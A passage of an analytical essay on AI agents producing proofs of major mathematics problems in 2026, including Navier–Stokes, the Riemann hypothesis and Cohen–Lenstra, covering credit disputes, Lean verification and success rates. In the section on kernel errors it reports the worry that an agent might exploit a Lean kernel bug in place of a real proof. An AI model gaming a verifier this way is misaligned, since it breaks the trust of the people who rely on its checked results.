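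The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found a proof of C and D on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

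In the solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. As it shrinks, it spins faster and faster, but its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI says its staff did not supply the mathematical argument and that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. But the staff did a good deal of steering, much as a research supervisor would. They picked Euler as a stepping stone, decided which problem deserved more computing power and made sure that the groups learned from one another.

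The write-up makes it difficult to say more precisely what humans contributed. An anonymous Belgian researcher complains in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that the manuscript names only "OPENAI" as its author, which hides what the staff did and what the agents did. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This would not undermine the theorem, since Lean checked a complete proof, but the paper's explanation of why the theorem is true would differ from the argument Lean checked.

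### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster published his statement late on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that OpenAI had at first said the model had been given only the problem statement, with very little human input. During a call on 6 September, he learned that a team had been involved, that they had tried several things and that they had started the model on easier problems. OpenAI confirmed most of this in its account two days later.

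Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof used an outside force. Almost nobody else he knew of was working on that version of the problem, and he didn't think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the official description lists the versions with a force, and OpenAI assigned them to separate groups of agents. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were also public, so agents with access to a cached copy of the internet could have read them.

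His question about training data is harder to settle. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. He wrote that he did not know and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. The company thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it "cannot rule out" this.

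If such data did help, data from drafts written before the breakthrough of 15 August would probably have been less useful than data from later ones, because progress was slow until then. OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, needs no force.

The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem was wrong, since they had solved a forced Euler problem, but it prompted OpenAI to start the run. A report that somebody has solved a problem is also a hint that the problem is within reach, and this hint came from people.

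The two sides also disagree about what happened in private. Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper presenting its Navier–Stokes result, and that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge, who works for a competitor, removed as an author. Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologized for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

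### The blow-up without a force

Most specialists had been working on the version of the Navier-Stokes problem without a force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considered the Clay problem settled but "the most important problem" still unsolved. Córdoba disagreed that a force is artificial, since every fluid we know of is subject to one. But on 17 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a very contrived force; the blow-up disappears if the force is removed.

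Buckmaster and Alpöge therefore needed a different method, and on 20 November they released a proof of blow-up with no force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and followed one of the routes that specialists had expected to work. They built an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

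The approximate solution is "discretely self-similar", which means that the same pattern of motion keeps recurring at smaller scales. Suppose each recurrence is half the size of the last. The equations then require it to move twice as fast and finish in a quarter of the time. If the first cycle takes one second, all the cycles together take

$$1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac43\text{ seconds},$$

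so the speed doubles infinitely many times before 4/3 seconds have passed.

The proof has a Lean version, but Tao writes that the paper still needs work before it is a proper, professionally written proof. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge could not risk waiting to polish the paper "after last time", as Shaw (2026) reports in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a more readable proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force.

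### A guided proof and a generic prompt

In early December, Google DeepMind posted a number theory proof that its agents had produced with one outside mathematician, Carlo Pagano of Concordia University. The proof concerns number systems in which factorization into primes is not unique. Among the numbers $a+b\sqrt{-5}$, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$, and none of these factors can be broken down further. Each system has a finite class group, which measures how badly unique factorization fails there.

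In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistics for these groups. One prediction is that the 5-torsion, the set of elements whose fifth power is the identity, has an average size of exactly 2 across all imaginary quadratic fields, the family that contains the example above. The size of the 5-torsion is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on). If only the sizes 1 and 5 occurred, an average of 2 would mean that a quarter of the groups had 5-torsion of size 5.

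Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971. For 5, nobody had even shown that the average stays bounded. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the best upper limit on the total for fields up to size X was about $X^{5/4}$ and had not improved since 2000. The prediction requires the total to grow in proportion to X.

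The DeepMind paper proves in 191 pages that the average is exactly 2. Pagano guided the agents, which ran on an internal version of Gemini 4 in two systems called Cogentic and Aletheia2. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the papers attribute the arguments to Cogentic. Cogentic also formalized the main theorems in Lean, but DeepMind had not yet released the code when Radar Digital published *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

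Anthropic's work on the zeta function in the summer of 2026 involved much less human direction. The zeta function is defined by the sum $1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\dots$, which mathematicians extend to complex values of s. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all its zeros except some that are easy to find lie on a single line. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.

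Claude did not prove the hypothesis in that run. METR's survey of discovery rates lists the outcome among AI discoveries but still counted the hypothesis as open in August, three months before Alpöge and an internal model proved it. Sumner's run is therefore evidence that a non-expert can get new mathematics from a generic prompt, but not that such a prompt is enough to solve a famous problem.

The table compares the four cases. A dash marks a stage where it is unclear who did the work.

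| Stage | Navier–Stokes with a force | Navier–Stokes without a force | Cohen–Lenstra for 5 | Zeta function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | OpenAI staff, after a rumour | Buckmaster and Alpöge | — | Sumner |
| Stating it | Fefferman; staff assigned the versions | Fefferman | Cohen and Lenstra | Riemann |
| Key idea | Agents, in an area that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had opened | People and AI, on a route specialists expected | Agents | Claude |
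| Steering | OpenAI staff, with Codex | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Pagano | Claude |
| Checking | GPT-6 Astra, with Lean | Lean | Cogentic, with Lean | — |
| Writing up | — | People and AI | — | — |

### Does a generic prompt hide expertise?

The cases above only partly bear out METR's warning about expertise hidden in the choice of problem, the training and the verification.

Sumner needed no expertise to choose the Riemann hypothesis, because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and OpenAI needed none to choose the Millennium problems. But somebody had to know that the Euler equations were a sensible intermediate step toward Navier–Stokes, and recognize that solving them made Navier–Stokes more promising than the other problems.

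The proof assistant Lean now does much of the checking, but mathematicians built the library it relies on, and someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Of the three human contributions, training remains the hardest to assess.

The Navier–Stokes run also shows that expertise can enter through later prompts. OpenAI showed Buckmaster a prompt as evidence that the model had worked from the problem statement alone. That prompt did not include the Euler solution, the extra agents or the insights that staff passed between groups. OpenAI's staff had also used Codex to write it, so the instruction did not come from a person alone.

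One reply to METR's point is that people can supply much of this expertise once and then reuse it. Suppose a system takes E hours of expert time to build and each problem then takes another c hours. Over n problems, the average is

$$\frac{E}{n}+c$$

hours per problem. If E is 100,000 and c is 5, the first problem takes 100,005 hours of expert time, but the average over 10,000 problems is only 15. A forecast about thousands of problems therefore depends mostly on c.

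Training and Lean's library belong in E, and most of OpenAI's steering could move there too. The staff tried an easier problem first, used its solution on the harder one, pooled the groups' insights and sent more agents where there was progress. Only the choice of Euler required knowing about fluids. A harness could do the rest automatically, and Codex already did some of it. The single-prompt runs behind OpenAI's October release suggest that c is already small for some problems.

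It's less clear that people can supply strategies once and reuse them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method worked for several fluid equations, but it is unlikely to help with prime numbers. If every major problem needs its own human strategy, the years spent developing each strategy belong in c. Agents would then solve many problems quickly at first by completing nearly finished human programmes, and slow down once those ran out.

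The Navier–Stokes results fit this pattern fairly well, since people had already outlined both approaches. Cohen–Lenstra fits less well because the best published bound was far from the prediction and had not improved in 26 years, although Pagano's guidance may have mattered a great deal. The unit distance disproof is a clearer exception. It relied on established number theory, but nobody had outlined a plan for applying that theory to the problem, and the model found the construction without any guidance.

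Researchers could test whether the human contribution was necessary by giving problems that people and AI solved together to newer models whose training data end before the solutions appeared. The more of these problems the models solved on their own, the weaker the case would be that people were needed.

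## How results are checked, and what an unreadable proof settles

Lean checked the results in most of the cases described so far, so their value as evidence depends on what a Lean check establishes. Lean's kernel, a small program, tests every step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel works correctly, any proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the original problem, whether the definitions behind it are right, and whether it contains an extra assumption.

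### When the formal statement is wrong

Consider again Erdős's conjecture that 4/n is always the sum of three fractions with 1 on top. A careless version in Lean might look like this:

```
theorem three_fractions (n : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 2) :
    ∃ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ c > 0 ∧
      4 / n = 1 / a + 1 / b + 1 / c
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and ∃ means "there exist". The statement goes wrong because Lean drops the remainder when it divides one whole number by another, so 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0. For every n above 4, choosing a = b = c = 2 turns the equation into 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. A beginner could prove this theorem in a few lines and the kernel would be right to accept the proof, but we would learn nothing about Erdős's conjecture from it. Writing `(4 : ℚ)` instead of `4` fixes the problem, because Lean then uses ordinary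 fractions throughout.

A slip in formalizing a true theorem can also produce a false statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it will compile. But an agent told to prove or disprove the statement could return a one-line "disproof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

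Extra assumptions are another danger. If a theorem assumes that n is both even and odd, any conclusion follows, because no such n exists. More realistically, a proof may assume the step that nobody can prove. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and readers can compare them with Lean's three standard ones. That list leaves out assumptions written into the theorem, so somebody has to read the theorem's statement to find them.

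For some theorems this is a lot of reading. Mathlib lacks several of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, and a proposed formal statement of it needs over 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence that no group was left off the list, since an omission would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that the definitions don't let too much onto the list, since that mistake would make the theorem easier to prove.

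Sometimes the theorem in the Lean code is not the one the paper claims to prove. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but counting every paper with Lean code as a formally verified result gives too high a total. Papers without Lean code carry more risk of error, and OpenAI has already withdrawn three of them over a sign error.

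### Errors in the kernel

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that researchers had found very few serious ones over many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people then worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, so that a false proof would have to pass all of them. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the kernel and this proof under Breitner's supervision, and that the official Lean kernel checked the proof. A fault in con-leche's compiler could still cause a wrong answer,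 so Breitner made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language.

Anyone may check a formal proof in principle, but checking a large one also takes a computer that few people own. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

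### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, except the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It is important because it limits the error in the logarithmic integral, a formula that estimates how many primes lie below x, to roughly √x times a logarithmic factor. For x = 10 billion, there are 455,052,511 primes and the estimate is about 3,100 too high, while √x is 100,000.

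*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes about six weeks of work, from 6 October to 16 November. The work started from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems by using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting and steered the search towards a similar situation for the integers. Claude then suggested imitating repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links.

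*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts:

1. The chains of theta lifts give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. For any small ε > 0, the sums stay below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ throughout stretches from Y to $Y^{3/2}$, with Y as large as one likes.
2. A zero with real part β adds a wave of height about $x^{\beta}$ to such a sum. If β were 0.7, say, the wave would sooner or later break through the limit. No zero can therefore have a real part above 1/2.
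3. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. Since none lies to the right, none lies to the left either, except for the easy ones.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first part.

Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. The code has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. It proves five main theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four are versions of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

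Statement match was easy to establish here, though it was very troublesome for the classification of finite simple groups. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib well before anybody had a proof, so they could not have adapted it to suit Alpöge's argument. Experts had also examined the statement. Volunteers put it in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

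Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib maintainers declared "full confidence" in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the university's servers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that an independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran another set of checks, put the chance that anything was fishy at "approximately zero".

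Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, including one that Buzzard was waiting for. They became less important on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it the next day after a five-hour run.

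On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claims to prove the same hypothesis by human means. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models found what they said were problems in the draft within hours. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theory blog, gives these reports little weight because ChatGPT often makes easily fixed errors sound serious. Experts may need months to decide whether the draft is right, whereas computers checked the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof in days.

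### The attempts at a readable version

Alpöge also had Claude write the proof in ordinary language. The draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) quotes him calling it an unreadable "travesty of 'slop'". Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either bigger or smaller than 1/2. Alpöge decided not to publish the draft, and says he has yet to master much of the mathematics in the proof.

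Others have got further with shorter texts. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen claims in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein, but it does not derive one arithmetic bound.

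People can already explain how a limit on the prime sums would imply the hypothesis, but they can't yet fully explain why the limit holds without relying on the Lean code. Holtz's paper appeared twelve days after the release, so progress has been fast, though fastest on the easier parts.

### A counterexample anyone can check

At the other extreme, Alpöge and Claude's July counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture takes two calculations to check. The first confirms that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and the second confirms that the map sends three different points to the same point.

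A simpler map shows how the first calculation goes. Write s = x + y and take

$$F(x,y)=(x+s^2,\; y-s^2).$$

The determinant combines the rates at which each output changes with x and with y:

$$(1+2s)(1-2s)-(2s)(-2s)=1-4s^2+4s^2=1.$$

The terms containing s cancel, so the determinant is 1 everywhere. This map is consistent with the conjecture because no two points land in the same place. Adding the two outputs gives x + y, which is s, and subtracting s² from one output and adding it to the other then recovers x and y.

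Checking Alpöge and Claude's map requires neither a large library nor experts on definitions. The two calculations confirm that the Jacobian conjecture is false, but they don't explain where the map came from or why mathematicians failed to find a counterexample in 87 years. The Riemann proof is harder to read, and it also leaves people with explaining to do.

### Whether a result is new

A correct proof may also have been published already. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as open, which meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

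Finding the papers was useful, and the benchmark OpenFrontiers-Bench now measures this kind of retrieval. The mistake was to count it as discovery.

People now catch such cases by searching for earlier solutions before they announce a result, as the Google DeepMind team behind Aletheia did. Tao and others keep a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems that separates solutions with no known precedent from those for which someone later found one. Mathematicians also tend to speak up when a new paper overlaps with their work, as Stephen Miller did about the sphere-packing result in August.

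These methods depend on somebody knowing the literature, so they work worst for obscure problems. Nobody could have overlooked a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a minor Erdős problem may have been solved in a remark in an old paper on another subject. Large counts of solved problems consist mostly of minor ones.

### The dispute over understanding

Mathematicians used to write up a proof before they claimed a theorem. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that Lean had become a time-stamp, a way to claim a result first and explain it later. Mathematicians are divided over whether this is acceptable.

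The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), run by mathematicians, formed that same month. *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) asks members to promise publicly not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. AHM condemned OpenAI's October release the day after it appeared. Its *Statements* (2026) says "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and calls the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship.

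Aaronson replied in an update to "The Mathocalypse" by asking readers to imagine G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent Hardy pages of strange new formulas. He added that the AHM speaks for its members and not for all mathematicians, though he agrees that they should press AI companies to behave better.

The comparison with Ramanujan is a good answer to the complaint that nobody asked for these results, but a weaker answer to the complaint about understanding. His formulas often came without proofs, and other mathematicians spent decades proving them and working out where they came from. Unexplained results can be worth having, but much of the value of Ramanujan's formulas came from that later work.

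Checking a proof can be hard even for an expert on the problem. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. OpenAI's release contained a proof. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes her as saying that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component achieves, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

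Other readers had an easier time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that within days of the release he recognized one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. How quickly people can learn from an AI proof evidently depends a great deal on how it is written and whether the right reader sees it.

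AHM (2026) also objected to the Riemann proof on the day it was announced, arguing that no human could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. The objection about correctness now looks weak. Full certainty isn't available for long human proofs either, and the checks made over the following week were stricter than any a journal's referees could carry out.

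The objection about responsibility is partly a matter of professional ethics. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it away instead, and argues that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true. The post concludes that "the work on RH can begin". This seems right as far as the release goes, since a dozen people started simplifying the code once it was public.

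The AHM's best argument is that the Riemann hypothesis mattered because it guided the growth of large areas of mathematics, and an unreadable proof does not advance understanding in the same way. Henry Wilton makes a broader version of this point among the October reactions. He calls open problems a resource, built up by mathematicians over decades or centuries, that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. On this view, answering hundreds of them at once uses up the resource. András Juhász of Oxford disagrees, arguing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

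Another worry is that having an answer may discourage people from looking for the explanation. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing his best theorem on the last slide of a conference talk and never writing down the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it, then realized that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. The Riemann proof has not discouraged people in this way so far, but the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics. Bessis's worry is most serious for the hundreds of October results that lack comparable appeal.

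### An answer and a solution

Knowing that a result is true can be useful in research even if nobody understands the proof. As Maier points out, thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they no longer need that assumption. One example is Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than $e^{\gamma}\,n\log\log n$, where γ ≈ 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality holds for every such n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Volunteers combined Alpöge's code with an existing formalization of this equivalence, and Lean's tools confirmed the inequality too.

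The Riemann hypothesis has been solved in the weak sense since 20 November 2026, and a forecast about how many questions agents will answer should count it. It has been only partly solved in the strong sense. Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years, according to Torres's summary of his post from the day of the announcement.

The two senses also have different bottlenecks. More computers can check more Lean proofs, but the number of specialists who can learn a new method grows slowly. AI models may ease that shortage, as they did for Moshkovitz, Sernau and Rubinstein. Number theorists will have good evidence that they understand the Riemann proof when they can use its chains of theta lifts to prove something else. The broader families of L-functions, which Alpöge's release does not cover, are an obvious place to try.

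## Success rates in the laboratories' own releases

A correct proof shows that an agent could solve one problem. Estimating how often agents solve problems of that kind also requires knowing how often they fail, but companies that announce their best results usually leave out the failures.

### The missing denominator

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems. If the model tried 20, it succeeded half the time, and we would expect it to solve about 50 of another 100 similar problems. If it tried 20,000, its success rate was 0.05%, and it would probably solve none of another 100. The ten proofs would look the same either way, so checking them would not reveal the success rate. Readers see those ten problems only because the model solved them, which is a selection effect.

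OpenAI presented the ten results in its August release as a selection and, as Willison noted, did not give the number of failures. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour from a mathematics blog that the team had tried "something like 500 problems". That would make the success rate about 2%, but the evidence is weak because the blog cited only unnamed sources. Even if the figure of 500 is right, the success rate could be higher, because Astra may have solved other problems that OpenAI did not include.

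The Navier–Stokes proof also came from a larger set of attempts, since OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and a few others. Solving one of the six is still remarkable, but the success rate is lower than if Navier–Stokes had been the only famous problem the company tried.

Adamczewski (2026) argues in *OEIS Open* that such announcements fall short of a systematic study, and the first reason he gives is that they include no list of attempts. Without one, nobody can calculate the success rate or the average cost of a solution.

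### OpenAI's release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model to the code-sharing site GitHub. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

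Publishing the 4,000 was a clear improvement on August. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company took advice from an independent group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study.

The 372 is a much more useful count of successes than the 722, because several manuscripts often deal with one problem. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science, divided into 40 groups. The group for the Unique Games Conjecture includes a proof of the conjecture and separate papers on Max-Cut and Vertex Cover, two optimization problems whose difficulty was already known to follow from the conjecture.

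Most commentators divide 372 by 4,000 and get 9.3%, which assumes that each group answers exactly one of the problems OpenAI posed. If OpenAI posed Max-Cut and Vertex Cover as separate problems, the model solved more than 372 of the 4,000. Even if every manuscript answered a separate problem, the rate would be only 18%.

More importantly, the 9.3% includes partial progress. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 5.9% of those posed) and solutions to special cases of another 27% (about 100, or 2.5% of those posed). The other 10% or so are presumably other kinds of partial progress, such as improved bounds.

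机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the release, includes examples of all of these. One paper proves that Catalan's constant, the sum 1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …, cannot be written as a fraction, which completely answers an old question. Another proves the Hodge conjecture for complex abelian varieties "with CM", which are unusually symmetric, but leaves the general conjecture open. A third concerns how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians knew that the answer was 5, 6 or 7, and the model ruled out 5.

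A partial result can be worth more than a full solution to a less important problem. The model proved in 199 pages that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was well short of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width before. The result limits the error in estimates of the number of primes below x to roughly $x^{7/8}$. For x = 10 billion, that is about 560 million, which is more than the number of primes below x, so the limit only becomes informative for much larger x.

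### Compute, errors and omissions

OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this would cost between $100 and $1,000, which is too little for anything like the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

The three-hour average covers only the attempts that produced results. If the failed attempts took just as long, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results and 51 hours for each full solution.

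The zeta result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours. The same is true of the Hodge result, which has no Lean proof either, as 机器之心 points out. These are two of the most striking results in the release, but they are weak evidence of what the model can do with one prompt and a few hours.

Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the release came with a complete Lean proof, whereas 机器之心 found Lean code for about 60% of the groups. Both figures could be right, because a group of several papers may count towards the 60% if only one of them has Lean code. 42% of the 722 manuscripts is about 303, close to the 290 results with Lean code in the previous section. OpenAI also said it would add more formalizations over time.

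Fortnow quotes OpenAI's warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The company withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count another 14 manuscripts that had needed repairs by 10 October, and they consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

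These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate, since mathematicians could not have read most of the release in four days. More errors would probably change the success rate only slightly, far less than the choice of whether to count partial results. If a fifth of the groups without any Lean code turned out to be wrong, that would remove about 30 of the 372 results, and the rate would fall from 9.3% to 8.6%.

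OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. In its announcement, the company promises statistics about the number of problems attempted, which are less informative than a list of the problems, and does not explain how it chose the 4,000. The 9.3% is too high for a typical open problem if OpenAI favoured problems that looked within reach, and too low if it favoured famous ones.

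### Google DeepMind's two lists

Google DeepMind had published more informative figures in May. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by George Tsoukalas, Anton Kovsharov, Sergey Shirobokov and colleagues, describes an agent called AlphaProof Nexus. Its most capable version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

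AlphaProof Nexus works on a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but contain gaps. Copies of Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches and can pass a single gap to AlphaProof, a program that specializes in finding Lean proofs. A second Gemini model ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system works more often on the higher-ranked ones. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps and passes a final check. The agent can also set the conjecture's truth value to "false" and prove that, so a disproof counts as a solution.

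*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, says the system autonomously solved "several open Erdős problems". That is true, but it leaves out how many problems the system attempted. It solved nine of 353, a rate of 2.5%, compared with 8.9% for the OEIS conjectures.

The OEIS list favoured problems that an agent had a good chance of solving. The DeepMind team began with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial and interesting, but not famous, and that looked like good candidates for automated proof. The team then dropped eight for technical reasons, leaving 492. Adamczewski thinks most of these have received little attention. For 47% of the 492, the OEIS entry lists no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%.

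Even the number of successes is a little uncertain. DeepMind reports 44 OEIS solutions and says a person reviewed each one for errors in the formal statement, but its public repository contains 38 proofs. Counting only those 38 would lower the success rate to 7.7%.

A success rate is harder to calculate for an earlier DeepMind project, which ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. The agent correctly answered the intended question for 13 of them, or 1.9%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) argues that this is not a success rate for proofs, because the agent found some of the 13 solutions in the literature. Bloom's website also listed the 700 problems as open, but nobody had confirmed this separately. If we count only the five new solutions that Feng and colleagues considered autonomous, the rate is 0.7%.

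### The OEIS list again

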